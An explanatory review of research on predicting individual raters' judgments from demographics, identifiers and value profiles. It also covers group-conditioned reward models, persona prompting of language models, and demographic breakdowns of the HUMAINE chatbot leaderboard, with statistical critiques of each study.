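Knowing a rater's group reduces the error in predicting a single rating by only 4%, compared with 20% for knowing the rater's leniency. But knowing the group removes all the error in predicting the group's average rating. Two studies using the same data and demographics could therefore reach different conclusions about whether demographics help, depending on whether they predict individual ratings or group averages.

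A group label helps most when the model has no ratings from the person. In the example, the label then reduces the error variance by 0.04. After five ratings, partial pooling has recovered most of that information from the person's own ratings, so the label reduces the variance by only 0.003. The label could help more if groups react differently to particular texts.

### Fine-tuning on demographics and identifiers

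Orlikowski and colleagues compared demographics with rater identifiers on five sets of ratings: the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails, the sentiment of tweets and the safety of the DICES-350 conversations. Together these contain 147,297 ratings of 21,632 texts by 2,614 people in the United States. The team fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, an open language model, with an added layer that predicts a rating. The model received one of four inputs:

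- the text alone
- the text and a line giving the rater's race, age, gender and education
- the text and an arbitrary number that identifies the rater
- the text with both the demographics and the number

Orlikowski and colleagues trained each version 30 times with different random seeds to detect small differences. They split the data in two ways. In one split, the model predicts how raters it has already seen will rate new texts, after training on about 29 to 244 ratings per person. In the other, it predicts the ratings of new raters, although it may have seen the texts. The score is macro-averaged F1, which combines precision and recall for each point on the scale and gives every point equal weight.

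| Input added to the text | Familiar raters, new texts | New raters |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | small gain on all five tasks | negligible |
| Identifier | much larger gain | negligible |
| Both | about the same as the identifier alone | negligible |

The identifier was bound to fail with new raters, but the result for demographics is surprising. If the model had learned how age or race affects ratings, it should also predict better for new raters of the same age or race.

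Orlikowski and colleagues suspected that the model was using demographics to identify individual raters. In the intimacy data, 16 raters are White women aged 18 to 24 with a college degree, but only one is a multiracial man aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, so his profile identifies him as well as an ID number would. When they scored raters with unique profiles separately from those with the most common ones, the first group had the largest gains and the second had no consistent gain.

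They also mention another possible explanation, that rare profiles go with unusual experiences that affect ratings more strongly. The failure on new raters doesn't rule this out, since a new rater with a rare profile may have no match in the training data. A useful control would shuffle the profiles among the raters and retrain the model. The shuffled profiles would still identify individual raters but would no longer carry real information about their demographics.

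The null result for new raters also has limits. The model learned from only 86 raters for safety and about 180 each for intimacy and offensiveness, which may be too few to learn a small group effect. F1 also counts only the model's top choice. Suppose older raters give a comment a 2 in 45% of cases and a 3 in 35%, while younger raters give it a 2 in 50% and a 3 in 25%. The best guess is 2 for both groups, so knowing a rater's age would improve the model's probabilities without changing its F1 score.

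A smaller experiment with Mistral 7B, covering familiar raters on two of the tasks, produced the same pattern. However, Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues in which demographics improved predictions over the text alone and identifiers made them worse, and suggest that the dataset or the model design might explain the difference. Neither study establishes which.

### Value profiles

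In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tried to describe raters in words that predict their answers better than demographics do. One language model writes a short description of the values that might explain some of a person's past answers. The team fine-tuned a second model to predict the person's answer to a new question from this "value profile". Raters can read and dispute their profiles, which they couldn't do with an embedding.

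The team used half of each dataset's raters for training and the other half for testing. The test raters were therefore new to the model, but each supplied at least two past answers. To compare ways of describing a rater, Sorensen and colleagues measured predictive information:

information = average loss without rater information − average loss with it

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's real answer. If a profile raises that probability from 50% to 60%, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.51, so the profile supplies 0.18 units of information. The loss reflects small changes in probability that F1 does not.

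Past answers were the most informative on the four largest datasets, which cover a US opinion survey, hate speech, moral judgments and the DICES-990 conversations. Profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro preserved more than 70% of that information. Demographics added little information, and the gain was generally not statistically significant. On the opinion survey, however, demographics were more informative than the profiles because the demographics included political affiliation. Hu and Collier had similarly found that demographic variables of this kind explain most of the variance in presidential votes but little in annotation.

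Demographics may still add information that the profiles lack, since the model generally performed best when given both. They are also easier to collect, because a developer can ask for someone's age and education before that person has rated anything, while a profile requires their ratings.

Sorensen and colleagues then sorted raters into clusters by assigning each person to whichever of a few shared profiles best predicted their past answers. Two clusters preserved 60% of the usable information on DICES and 51% on the opinion survey, and eight did about as well as individual profiles. On hate speech and moral judgments, clusters preserved much less, though still at least 20%. Grouping raters into eight clusters by how they answered predicted ratings better than grouping them by any single demographic trait.

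For safety ratings, the term "value profile" may overstate how much the profiles capture raters' values. A profile such as "this person rarely objects to anything" would predict many DICES ratings through leniency alone, and two clusters could largely separate lenient raters from severe ones. Comparing each profile's predictions with those from a single sentence stating the rater's average rating would show how much of the profile's information concerns values.

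### Models built around groups

Xu and colleagues argue that demographics fail in other models because a single network has to represent every group. Their DEM-MoE is a "mixture of experts", a set of small networks with a gate that chooses which of them handle each rating. Its input, x, joins vectors for the text, the rater and her demographic groups. When the gate selects two experts, the output is

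p₁ × f₁(x) + p₂ × f₂(x)

where f₁ and f₂ are the experts' outputs and p₁ and p₂ are weights from the gate. A final layer turns this into a rating. Extra terms in the training objective encourage the experts to differ and members of different groups to use different ones.

Xu and colleagues tested DEM-MoE on the offensiveness, politeness and DICES-350 data, on Kumar and colleagues' toxicity ratings, and on a new set of 2,230 excerpts from conversations between doctors and patients with prostate cancer. The baselines included jury learning, Deng and colleagues' embeddings, a fine-tuned Llama model and a text-only model. None of the test texts appeared in the training data, but most of the raters did, except in the toxicity data.

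DEM-MoE had the lowest average error in every demographic category on toxicity. It also led on offensiveness in every category except race, and on the medical conversations in every category except gender, where it tied with the best model. On politeness, it tied with the best models in two categories. It did worse on DICES, where Llama was best and two of DEM-MoE's experts handled nearly all raters regardless of their group.

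These comparisons support the design as a whole, but they don't show how much demographics contribute, because DEM-MoE also includes an embedding for each rater and differs from the baselines in both architecture and inputs. A gain for Black raters could come from learning each rater's habits better, without learning anything these raters share. Retraining DEM-MoE with shuffled demographics would test this too.

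Xu and colleagues attribute the pattern of results partly to the strength of the demographic signal, which they measure by regression coefficients. The largest coefficient for politeness is 1.43, for race. But a trait with a large coefficient can explain little of the variance in ratings if few raters have it. For example, if ratings had a total variance of 1 and 1% of raters had a trait that raised their ratings by 1.43 points, the trait would explain only 2% of the variance. This may be why politeness ratings look strongly related to demographics in their regressions, while Hu and Collier found that raters' recorded traits explained 1.4% of the variance in ratings of emails.

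Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, model a relationship instead, that between the rater's group and the group a comment targets. Their model, SAJ-MTL, needs no identifiers for individual raters. It first adds three vectors,

z = text + rater's group + target group

and then passes z through two heads, one for the rater's group and one for the target group, and sums their outputs. Each head sees both groups through z, so the model can represent a particular reaction by Black raters to comments about Black people without a separate head for every pair. With four groups of raters and four of targets, it needs 8 heads instead of 16.

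Gupta and colleagues trained SAJ-MTL on the Measuring Hate Speech data and on Kumar and colleagues' ratings, using four racial groups. They compared it with two baselines. TextAug adds words about the rater's group to the comment, and CondMTL has a head for each target group but doesn't use the rater's identity. SAJ-MTL classifies a comment using only the predicted judgment of the group it targets, so for a comment about Asian people it uses the predicted judgment of Asian raters.

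| Result on the Measuring Hate Speech data | SAJ-MTL | TextAug | CondMTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro F1, targets marked by people | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Macro F1, targets detected by software | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Largest gap in recall between groups, targets marked by people | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.29 |

The gains are large, but TextAug also receives the rater's group, so its deficit of 0.10 must come from how it uses that information or from how it was trained. TextAug has 67 million trainable weights, for example, while SAJ-MTL has about 0.6 million. The comparison with CondMTL is more relevant to whether the rater's group helps, though that model also differs in design. Neither baseline uses only the text, and neither identifies individual raters, so the experiment doesn't address the main finding of *Beyond Demographics*.

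### Individuals, averages and disagreement

SAJ-MTL predicts a group's judgment, so two White raters who read the same comment get the same prediction. Gupta and colleagues trained one version on a single consolidated label per group and another on every member's label, which they say captures disagreement within groups. The second version can learn that White raters are split on a comment, but not which of them will object. Its macro F1 was 0.65, compared with 0.64 for the first, a difference within the variation between training runs.

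DEM-MoE's main results concern predictions of individual ratings. Xu and colleagues report them by group, but each group's figure is the average error on separate ratings, not the error in the group's average rating. They also tested how well the model predicts each text's average rating, including averages over raters it had never seen. All unseen raters share one default embedding, so the model can distinguish them only by their demographics. DEM-MoE was at least comparable with jury learning and the text-only model on these averages, but predicting a text's average accurately doesn't show that it predicted any particular rater well.

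Predicting how much people disagree is a third task. Orlikowski and colleagues divided texts into those with high and low disagreement and compared the predicted and actual distributions of ratings. They measured the difference with the earth mover's distance, which is the amount of probability that must move along the scale multiplied by how far it moves. If half the raters give a 2 and half give a 4, a prediction that everyone will give a 3 is off by 1 point. On texts with high disagreement, adding demographics reduced the distance, and adding identifiers reduced it further. On texts with low disagreement, adding either made much less difference.

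Part of this improvement may be automatic. A text-only model predicts the same label for every rater of a text, so it can never predict disagreement if the comparison counts predicted labels. Any input that differs between raters lets the predictions vary, even if the model assigns them to the wrong people. A developer who needs only the amount of disagreement can more simply train a text-only model to predict the whole distribution of labels. Such a model could learn that half of all readers will find a joke offensive without identifying which half.

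### Prompting a model with a demographic profile

The simplest method requires no training. A developer tells a language model to answer as, for example, a Black woman aged 30 to 34. When Orlikowski and colleagues tried this with Llama 3, adding demographics to the prompt had inconsistent effects, and the model predicted individual ratings poorly.

Xu and colleagues prompted four models to adopt raters' demographic profiles. The best, Llama 3.3 70B, had an average error of 0.93 points on toxicity, compared with 1.05 for always guessing the dataset's mean, but it did worse than the mean on politeness and the medical conversations. It may have succeeded on toxicity by reading the comment rather than by using the profile. They also added simulated ratings to DEM-MoE's training data. This helped most on offensiveness and DICES, where, to their surprise, randomly chosen profiles worked better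 than profiles selected to represent a range of views. This suggests that the simulated ratings didn't help by supplying the views of particular groups, since careful selection should then have worked at least as well.

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested whether a profile moves a model's answers toward those of the group it names. They gave 23 open models texts from the offensiveness, politeness and intimacy data, with and without a profile of one or two traits. For each text, they compared the model's probabilities for the five possible ratings with the ratings from members of that group:

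alignment = 1 − (earth mover's distance / 4)

Without a profile, the models matched White raters better than Black or Asian raters on average, and college-educated raters better than others. Adding a profile improved alignment for 10 of the 11 "base" models, which have only learned to continue text. Among the 12 models also trained to follow instructions, adding a profile improved alignment for five, reduced it for five and left two unchanged.

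The effect on instruction-trained models differs widely between groups, which the average doesn't show. On offensiveness, a Black profile reduced alignment with Black raters by 0.074, or about 0.3 points on the rating scale, and a profile of a Black woman reduced it by 0.087. The references for minority groups are less reliable because each text has only about six ratings, few of them from any one minority. Occhipinti and colleagues checked their group comparisons using references matched for the number of raters and a measure that ignores the spread of the ratings.

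They conclude that demographic profiles activate stereotypes in the models. Black raters' offensiveness scores were 0.21 points above the overall average, but a profile of a Black person raised the models' scores by 0.32 points. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet a profile of a woman raised the models' scores by 0.16 points.

However, the loss of alignment also depends on where the model started, so it doesn't prove that a model has the group difference wrong. Scores rose by 0.32 points and alignment fell by 0.3 points, so almost all of the movement was away from Black raters' scores. This suggests that the models were already rating comments as more offensive than Black raters did before the profiles were added. On politeness, the models started too low, and profiles improved alignment mostly by raising the models' scores.

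Comparing two profiles removes this starting error. The table makes this comparison using the average shifts that Occhipinti and colleagues report for instruction-trained models, converted to points on the 5-point scale.

| Difference in average rating | Human raters | Prompted models |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black minus White | +0.28 | +0.42 |
| Offensiveness, Asian minus White | +0.06 | +0.14 |
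| Offensiveness, women minus men | −0.01 | +0.17 |
| Politeness, Black minus White | +0.12 | −0.19 |
| Politeness, Asian minus White | −0.10 | −0.09 |
| Politeness, women minus men | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| Intimacy, Black minus White | +0.17 | +0.19 |
| Intimacy, Asian minus White | −0.12 | +0.07 |
| Intimacy, women minus men | +0.12 | +0.06 |

The prompted models get the direction right in six of the nine comparisons, and two of the estimates are within 0.02 points of the human difference. Their answers therefore seem to contain some information about group averages, even on offensiveness, where alignment fell the most. But the human differences are uncertain, and the models' answers don't show which comparisons are wrong. A developer who used these prompts to learn how Black and White raters differ would get nearly the right difference for intimacy, an exaggerated one for offensiveness and one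 in the wrong direction for politeness.

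## Training models on the feedback of one demographic group

Telling a language model which group to imitate does not reliably make it rate as that group does. Developers can instead train on the group's own feedback. A demographically conditioned reward model gives each response a score with two parts:

score for a group = shared score + group term

The shared score comes from everyone's feedback and the group term from the feedback of the group's members. In pairwise data, a member chooses A over B with probability

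P(A over B) = σ([s(A) − s(B)] + [d(A) − d(B)])

where s is the shared score and d is the group term. The group term has to vary with the response, because a constant would cancel. Suppose the shared score puts A ahead by 1.0, but something about A costs it 0.6 points with this group. Members then choose A 60% of the time, compared with 73% without the group term. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a system of this type, PAL, which learns one space of preferences for everybody together with reward functions for individuals or subgroups.

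A developer can also train a separate model for each group. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), the typical approach is to cluster raters by demographics or by their preferences and fit a reward to each cluster. If the models share no parameters, each must learn everything from one group's data, including what all groups agree on, such as that a relevant answer is better than an irrelevant one. Chance patterns in that data can then look like differences between groups. A single model conditioned on group can reduce this risk by partially pooling the group terms.

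In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured how the groups' ratings differed, then trained separate models.

### Group effects in the ratings

Ali and colleagues recruited 1,095 people online, about half in the United States and half in Germany. Each person rated five prompt-response pairs, drawn at random from a pool of 1,761, for toxicity, stereotypical bias, sensitivity, emotional awareness and helpfulness. This produced 5,475 ratings per dimension and 27,375 in all, with an average of 3.1 raters per pair. All the prompts concern gender. The responses came from an "uncensored" language model that was sometimes told, for example, to answer as someone who believes in patriarchy.

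Participants used a 5-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". For the analysis, the team merged the answers into disagree, neutral and agree, and fitted an ordinal mixed model to each dimension:

log [P(answer above k) / P(answer k or below)] = country + gender + age + politics + ethnicity + participant + context − τₖ

The first five terms are fixed effects, and the participant and context terms are random intercepts. "Context" seems to mean the instruction to the language model, since the paper's appendix uses the word that way. If so, the model has no term for the individual response, and its coefficients are probably somewhat too close to zero, because omitting a source of variation shrinks logistic coefficients.

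The table lists every effect with p below 0.05. The reference group is White, liberal American women aged 18 to 30.

| Quality rated | Raters | Coefficient | Odds ratio | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Men | −0.197 | 0.82 | 0.002 |
| Stereotypical bias | Men | −0.234 | 0.79 | < 0.001 |
| Sensitivity | Conservatives | 0.246 | 1.28 | 0.006 |
| Sensitivity | Black raters | 0.459 | 1.58 | < 0.001 |
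| Emotional awareness | Conservatives | 0.240 | 1.27 | 0.010 |
| Emotional awareness | Black raters | 0.362 | 1.44 | 0.001 |
| Helpfulness | Aged 51 to 60 | −0.521 | 0.59 | < 0.001 |

Ali and colleagues report that men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did. This figure comes from an odds ratio of 0.82, so it means that men had 18% lower odds of giving a higher toxicity rating, not that their ratings were 18% lower. If 40% of women agree that a response is toxic, the model predicts that about 35% of otherwise similar men will agree. The "44% higher" emotional awareness among Black raters would likewise raise agreement from 40% to 49%. The paper's other percentages for group effects are also changes in odds. The correct figure for conservatives on emotional awareness is 27.1%, not the 27.9% given in the abstract, which is the figure for sensitivity.

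Each of the seven effects explains less than 1% of the variance on the model's hidden scale. The five regressions have 70 demographic coefficients, so chance alone would produce three or four with p below 0.05. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, leaves three significant effects: those for men on bias, Black raters on sensitivity, and people aged 51 to 60 on helpfulness. The correction is strict here because ratings of the same response on different dimensions are related.

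A general habit of agreeing with statements probably doesn't explain the results for Black and conservative raters, because it would also have raised their ratings for toxicity and bias, and those barely differ from the reference group's.

### Models trained on each group's ratings

Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned seven open language models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the outputs for toxicity from 0 to 1 and marked each one as emotionally aware or not. Its scores agreed with those of two human experts 85% of the time on a sample of 50 responses.

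Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 0.049, and training on White raters' ratings instead of Black raters' raised it by 0.046. The paper's introduction reports these differences as 3.4, 5.0 and 4.7 percentage points.

Black and conservative raters had given the original responses higher marks for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower. Ali and colleagues attribute the differences between models to fundamental differences in how groups judge harm and emotional quality. But if the pairs were built as the paper describes, from a higher-rated and a lower-rated response, the average shifts in the table cannot be the direct cause, because a shift common to all Black raters would cancel when the two ratings are compared.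 The groups would have to prefer different responses, and the regression has no term for differences in which response a group prefers.

Individual raters' leniency may not cancel out when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Someone who rates five items out of 1,761 will rarely rate both responses, so the two ratings usually come from different people.

Chance differences between the training sets could also explain the contrasts. The 138 Black participants gave at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. If the matched White sample also has 690, only about a third of the responses in one set appear in the other. All seven models trained on the same ratings, so a chance pattern in those ratings could shift all of them in the same direction. The p-values reflect variation between and within models, but not variation from recruiting different raters.

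*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026), a study of side effects from training on groups' opinions, describes a suitable control, which is to divide respondents at random into pseudo-groups. If models trained on two random halves of the participants also differed by about 0.04, Ali and colleagues' comparisons would provide little evidence of demographic differences.

The evaluation also doesn't show whether each model suits the group whose ratings it was trained on. If Black raters value different things in an emotionally aware reply, a model that learned this could get lower scores from GPT-4o-mini but higher scores from Black readers.

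### Rating scales and disagreement

Ali and colleagues found that the format of the training data also affected toxicity. The table shows the change in toxicity relative to the models before fine-tuning. The label counts are calculated from the size of the dataset and the share of responses on which raters disagreed, about 85%.

| Training data | Change in toxicity | Labels available |
|---|---|---|
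| All ratings, 5-point scale | −0.242 | 5,475 |
| All ratings, 3-point scale | −0.225 | 5,475 |
| All ratings, agree or disagree, without neutral answers | −0.198 | under 5,475 |
| Average rating of each response | −0.229 | 1,761 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 | 1,761 |
| One rater per response | −0.146 | 1,761 |
| Unanimous responses only | −0.039 | about 260 |

The paper reports that the 5-point scale reduced toxicity 22% more than the binary one, and that keeping all ratings reduced it 53% more than majority voting. In absolute terms, these differences are 0.044 and 0.084, compared with 0.035 between women's and men's ratings on the same measure. Keeping all ratings therefore mattered more than twice as much as the raters' gender, while the scale mattered only slightly more than gender.

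Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a meaningful signal, but averaging, which also discards the disagreement, worked nearly as well as keeping every rating. Majority voting is a poor way to combine about three ratings on a 5-point scale, because it picks one at random when all three differ. This may be why it did hardly better than using one rater. The conditions also differ in the amount of data, most of all for the unanimous responses. A fairer test would use the same number of labels in each condition.

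### How much members of a group agree

A model trained on a group's feedback is easier to interpret when the group's members agree with one another. In these data they agree only moderately. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was 0.33 among conservatives, 0.35 among White raters, 0.38 among women and among men, 0.39 among liberals and 0.44 among Black raters. An alpha of 0.38 means that women's disagreement about the same response was 62% of the level expected by chance.

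Suppose women's shared judgments account for 38% of the variance in a single rating. If two responses are each rated once, by different women, and the ratings are roughly normal, the two ratings will put the responses in the same order as women's average judgments about 71% of the time. Training on many such pairs can still recover the average, but many individual women would disagree with the resulting model. Calculating alpha for men and women together would help show whether gender matters. Men's and women's average ratings differ so little that the combined alpha should also be close to 0.38, unless men and women disagree about particular responses.

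The alpha for Black raters is uncertain, because only about 100 responses would have had two or more Black raters if raters were assigned at random. The figures are also for toxicity, while the contrasts by politics and ethnicity are for emotional awareness.

Some disagreement within groups may come from raters who contradict themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) tried to predict this inconsistency in PRISM and PluriHarms from raters' demographics and other traits. Adding these traits to mixed models hardly reduced the unexplained variance, so training on one demographic group is unlikely to filter out inconsistent raters.

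The way training pairs are built can also hide disagreement. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, each pair labels the group's most common answer as preferred and another answer as rejected, even if a large minority chose the rejected one.

### When raters choose their own topics

Ali and colleagues drew every participant's items at random from the same pool, so groups did not systematically receive different topics. Translation could still affect comparisons between countries, because German participants read translated items.

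PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, which makes group differences harder to interpret. Suppose everyone rates replies about cooking 70 and replies about abortion 50. If 80% of one group's conversations and 40% of the other's concern cooking, and the rest concern abortion, the groups' average ratings will be 66 and 58. A model could learn this 8-point gap as a group effect even though the groups have identical tastes. An analyst can compare ratings within each topic, but only for topics that both groups discussed. Raj cites a 2025 paper by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar that uses a causal framework to analyze this kind of confounding by user-specific factors.

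Pairwise choices remove the 8-point gap, because both replies answer the same prompt. Preferences for particular features can still depend on the topic. Movva, Milli and colleagues (*What's In My Human Feedback?*, 2026) found that emphasizing sustainability lowered a reply's win rate by 34 percentage points in the Community Alignment data, although three-quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political center or on the left. After reading examples, they concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. If one group had mostly written prompts like these and another had asked about the environment, a group term could make the groups appear to hold opposing views on environmentalism, even though neither had expressed a view on it.

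The candidate replies also limit what a group term can learn. If both replies are always secular, raters' choices cannot show a preference for traditional over secular values. Raters in PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction to start conversations about values, but PRISM's replies came from 21 language models, while Community Alignment's came from one model asked for four replies with diverse values. Movva and colleagues found that PRISM's replies differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer, and that Community Alignment's differ mostly in content. Group models trained on the two datasets could therefore differ even if the same people had made all the choices.

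### Which groups existing reward models agree with

A reward model without any group term can still match some groups' opinions better than others'. Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested this on seven open reward models. Each model scored every possible answer to a question, and Yang converted the scores into probabilities:

P(answer) = exp(reward for that answer) / sum of exp(reward) over all answers

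Yang then scored their agreement with each group's answers from 0 to 1, much as Occhipinti and colleagues measured alignment.

On PRISM, agreement with respondents as a whole ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across models. Yang concludes that agreement depended more on the model than on the demographic group. Part of the difference between models may come from the scale of their rewards. If 60% of people answer yes, a reward gap of 0.4 between yes and no predicts that share. Multiplying all the rewards by five would raise the predicted share to 88% and lower the agreement score, although the model would still rank yes above no.

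The order of the groups was more consistent between models on OpinionQA, a set of 493 questions from American opinion surveys. The rank correlation averaged 0.67 across all groups, but it was 0.91 among income groups and only 0.30 among ethnic groups. Models agreed most with people from the American South and people with less formal education, and less with some religious groups and people with more extreme political views.

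Models can show this consistency without sharing those groups' opinions, because a model that spreads its probability evenly will match a divided group better than a united one, whatever either group believes. On PRISM, where groups asked different questions, the correlations by trait ranged from 0.08 to 0.66.

Yang also tried adding descriptions of demographic groups to the prompts, but this barely changed the models' agreement with those groups. The result is weak evidence about conditioned reward models, because these seven models were not trained on feedback labeled by group. Most of the tests date from 2024, so newer models may behave differently.

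### Learning preferences without declared groups

A developer can avoid demographic labels by inferring preferences from each rater's choices. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* considers a separate model for every user infeasible because each person provides too little data. Variational preference learning instead uses one reward model for everyone and gives it a vector, z, for each rater. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, write the model as

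P(A over B) = σ(r(A, z) − r(B, z))

An encoder network takes several pairs with the rater's choices and produces a mean and variance for the rater's vector, z. Training improves predictions of the rater's other choices and penalizes departures from a common prior distribution. The penalty works like partial pooling. Unlike jury learning, this method can add a new rater without retraining, because the encoder infers z from a few choices.

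Comparisons don't determine the scale of the rewards, so different vectors can produce rewards on very different scales. Poddar and colleagues correct this by replacing each reward with the average probability, always between 0 and 1, that the response would be preferred to others in the data.

Poddar and colleagues simulated users who chose responses for either helpfulness or honesty. A single reward model based on GPT-2 predicted 49.8% of choices correctly, and variational preference learning predicted 74.8%. With four types of user, the figures were 53.5% and 61.5%. These tests favor variational preference learning because the researchers removed pairs on which all users agreed, and because every simulated user follows one of a few fixed rules, while real raters may not form such clear types.

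As with other annotator embeddings, a developer cannot easily tell what the numbers in z mean. Movva and colleagues instead estimate personal weights on features that people can read. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each input with a few active features from a larger set. It describes the difference between two replies with about four of 32 features, and a language model then puts each feature into words. For one feature and one rater,

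P(A over B) = σ(α + β × feature + γ × difference in length)

Here β is a random slope, and its standard deviation across raters, τ, measures how much they differ in their taste for the feature.

In the Community Alignment dataset, raters differed most on paragraphs versus bulleted lists (τ = 0.42, compared with 0.22 for the next feature). Most raters preferred lists, but the model estimates that 18% preferred paragraphs. Learning each rater's weight for this one feature from up to 16 of their conversations improved predictions of their other choices by up to 1.1% in AUC, the chance that the model ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one.

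The gain is small, and Movva and colleagues acknowledge that less readable methods may achieve a larger one. But their method lets a developer personalize layout without personalizing political content, which reduces the risk of echo chambers. Movva and colleagues also found features whose effects vary with country, gender or politics. A group term built from such features would let a developer check whether a model had learned a group's taste in formatting or its political opinions.

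## HUMAINE: ranking language models by demographic group

A shared score with group terms can also rank finished language models. Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, does this with HUMAINE, a public leaderboard based on people's choices between chatbots. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes a version in which 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom compared 28 models of the 2025 generation. All three researchers work for Prolific, which benefits commercially from their argument that leaderboards need recruited, representative panels.

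Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous models at once. The conversation had to last at least three turns, and the median was six. Identical messages keep the two conversations comparable, although a follow-up question may suit one model's last reply better than the other's.

Participants then answered five questions by choosing model A, model B or a tie. Four questions covered task performance; communication style; fluidity; and trust, ethics and safety. The fifth asked for the overall winner. The first four came from a pilot in which 514 Americans rated models on 30 aspects. Many of these ratings were correlated, so the team merged them.

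Prolific recruited participants for 22 groups: three age bands and four ethnic groups in each of the United States and the United Kingdom, three US political affiliations, and five UK political parties. Each group had its own tournament, in which an algorithm paired models when the winner was hard to predict. The analysis pools the comparisons from all the tournaments.

### The hierarchical Bradley-Terry-Davidson model

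The model extends Bradley-Terry in two ways. It allows ties, which is Davidson's contribution, and it lets a language model's skill vary with the rater's groups. For one question and one rater, the advantage of model A over model B is

η = (θ_A − θ_B) + (1/√3) × (u_A − u_B)

where θ is a model's baseline skill. Each u is the sum of three adjustments to that model's skill, for the rater's age band, ethnicity and politics. If a rater's group on one axis is unknown, that adjustment is zero. The chances of the three answers are

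P(A) = e^η / Z, P(tie) = ν / Z, P(B) = e^(−η) / Z

with Z = e^η + e^(−η) + ν. The tie parameter ν is larger for questions on which people often see no difference. Without ties, P(A) would be σ(2η), so a one-point gap counts for twice as much here as in the Bradley-Terry formula given earlier.

Suppose A's baseline advantage is 0.2 and ν is 0.2. If a rater's age adjustment favors B by 0.5, η becomes 0.2 − 0.5/√3, or about −0.09.

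| Rater | Picks A | Tie | Picks B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustments | 54.5% | 8.9% | 36.5% |
| Age adjustment favors B by 0.1 | 51.9% | 9.0% | 39.1% |
| Age adjustment favors B by 0.5 | 41.4% | 9.1% | 49.5% |

The adjustments on each axis come from a normal distribution whose spread, τ, is estimated from the data. If age bands agree about most language models, τ for age is small and partial pooling pulls all the age adjustments toward zero. The prior on τ is exponential with a rate of 12, which gives it a mean of about 0.08 and only a 5% chance of exceeding 0.25. The table's second rater is therefore more typical under this prior than the third.

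Petrova and colleagues divide by √3 because the sum of three independent adjustments with equal spread has √3 times the spread of one. The division makes large group differences less probable under the prior by reducing the expected spread from 0.08 to 0.05 on the scale of η. The model can still fit the same differences, since larger adjustments would offset the division.

### Weighting the groups

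The leaderboard should describe the population, but Prolific recruited similar numbers from large and small groups. Post-stratification corrects this by averaging each model's adjustments with the groups' population shares as weights:

population skill = θ + (1/√3) × (weighted average for age + ethnicity + politics)

The invented example below uses only age. Model A has a baseline skill of 0.10, with adjustments of +0.3 for people aged 18 to 34, 0 for those aged 35 to 54, and −0.3 for those aged 55 and over. Model B has a skill of 0.09 in every age group.

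| Age mix (18–34, 35–54, 55+) | Weighted adjustment | A's skill | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 0 | 0.10 | A |
| Population: 28%, 32%, 40% | −0.036 | 0.08 | B |
| Mostly young panel: 70%, 20%, 10% | +0.18 | 0.20 | A |

Weighting to the population reverses the order of A and B, but they are nearly tied with or without weighting. The young panel is more misleading because it puts A about ten percentage points ahead of B.

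Petrova and colleagues use the population skills to calculate a score for each model, its expected number of points from one contest with each of the other 27. A win is worth one point and a tie half a point. They repeat the calculation for many draws of the parameters to find the uncertainty in the scores and the chance that each model is truly first.

These weights correct only for the traits in the model. People over 55 who take online studies may be more comfortable with technology than others their age, and giving them more weight would not remove that difference. The model also omits gender and education. Petrova and colleagues describe all the weights as census data, but neither country's census records political affiliation, so the political weights must come from another source.

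### How rankings differed between groups

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. To compare the demographic axes, Petrova and colleagues measured how far a model's rank in one group was from its overall rank. The average shift was 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups.

Mistral's Magistral Medium shows the age difference most clearly. Among people aged 18 to 34, it ranked first in the United States and second in the United Kingdom. Among those aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the United States and tenth in the United Kingdom. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older people than with younger ones, and led in the older groups in both countries.

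Rank shifts can exaggerate differences in preference. Petrova and colleagues found many of the lower-ranked models statistically indistinguishable, and a tiny change in skill can move a model past several others that close to it. If five models were 0.01 apart on the skill scale and the top one lost 0.05, it would fall to last place, but its chance of winning any one contest would drop by only about two percentage points.

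Sampling error also changes ranks, and dividing votes by group makes them scarce. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reuses HUMAINE data to study disagreement between ethnic and political groups. It keeps only 15 of the 33 models then available so that the comparisons within each group are sufficiently connected. Even so, the smallest ethnic group has only 1,392 votes, about 13 for each of the 105 possible pairs. The Bradley-Terry model helps because it estimates 15 skills from all the pairs together instead of 105 separate win rates.

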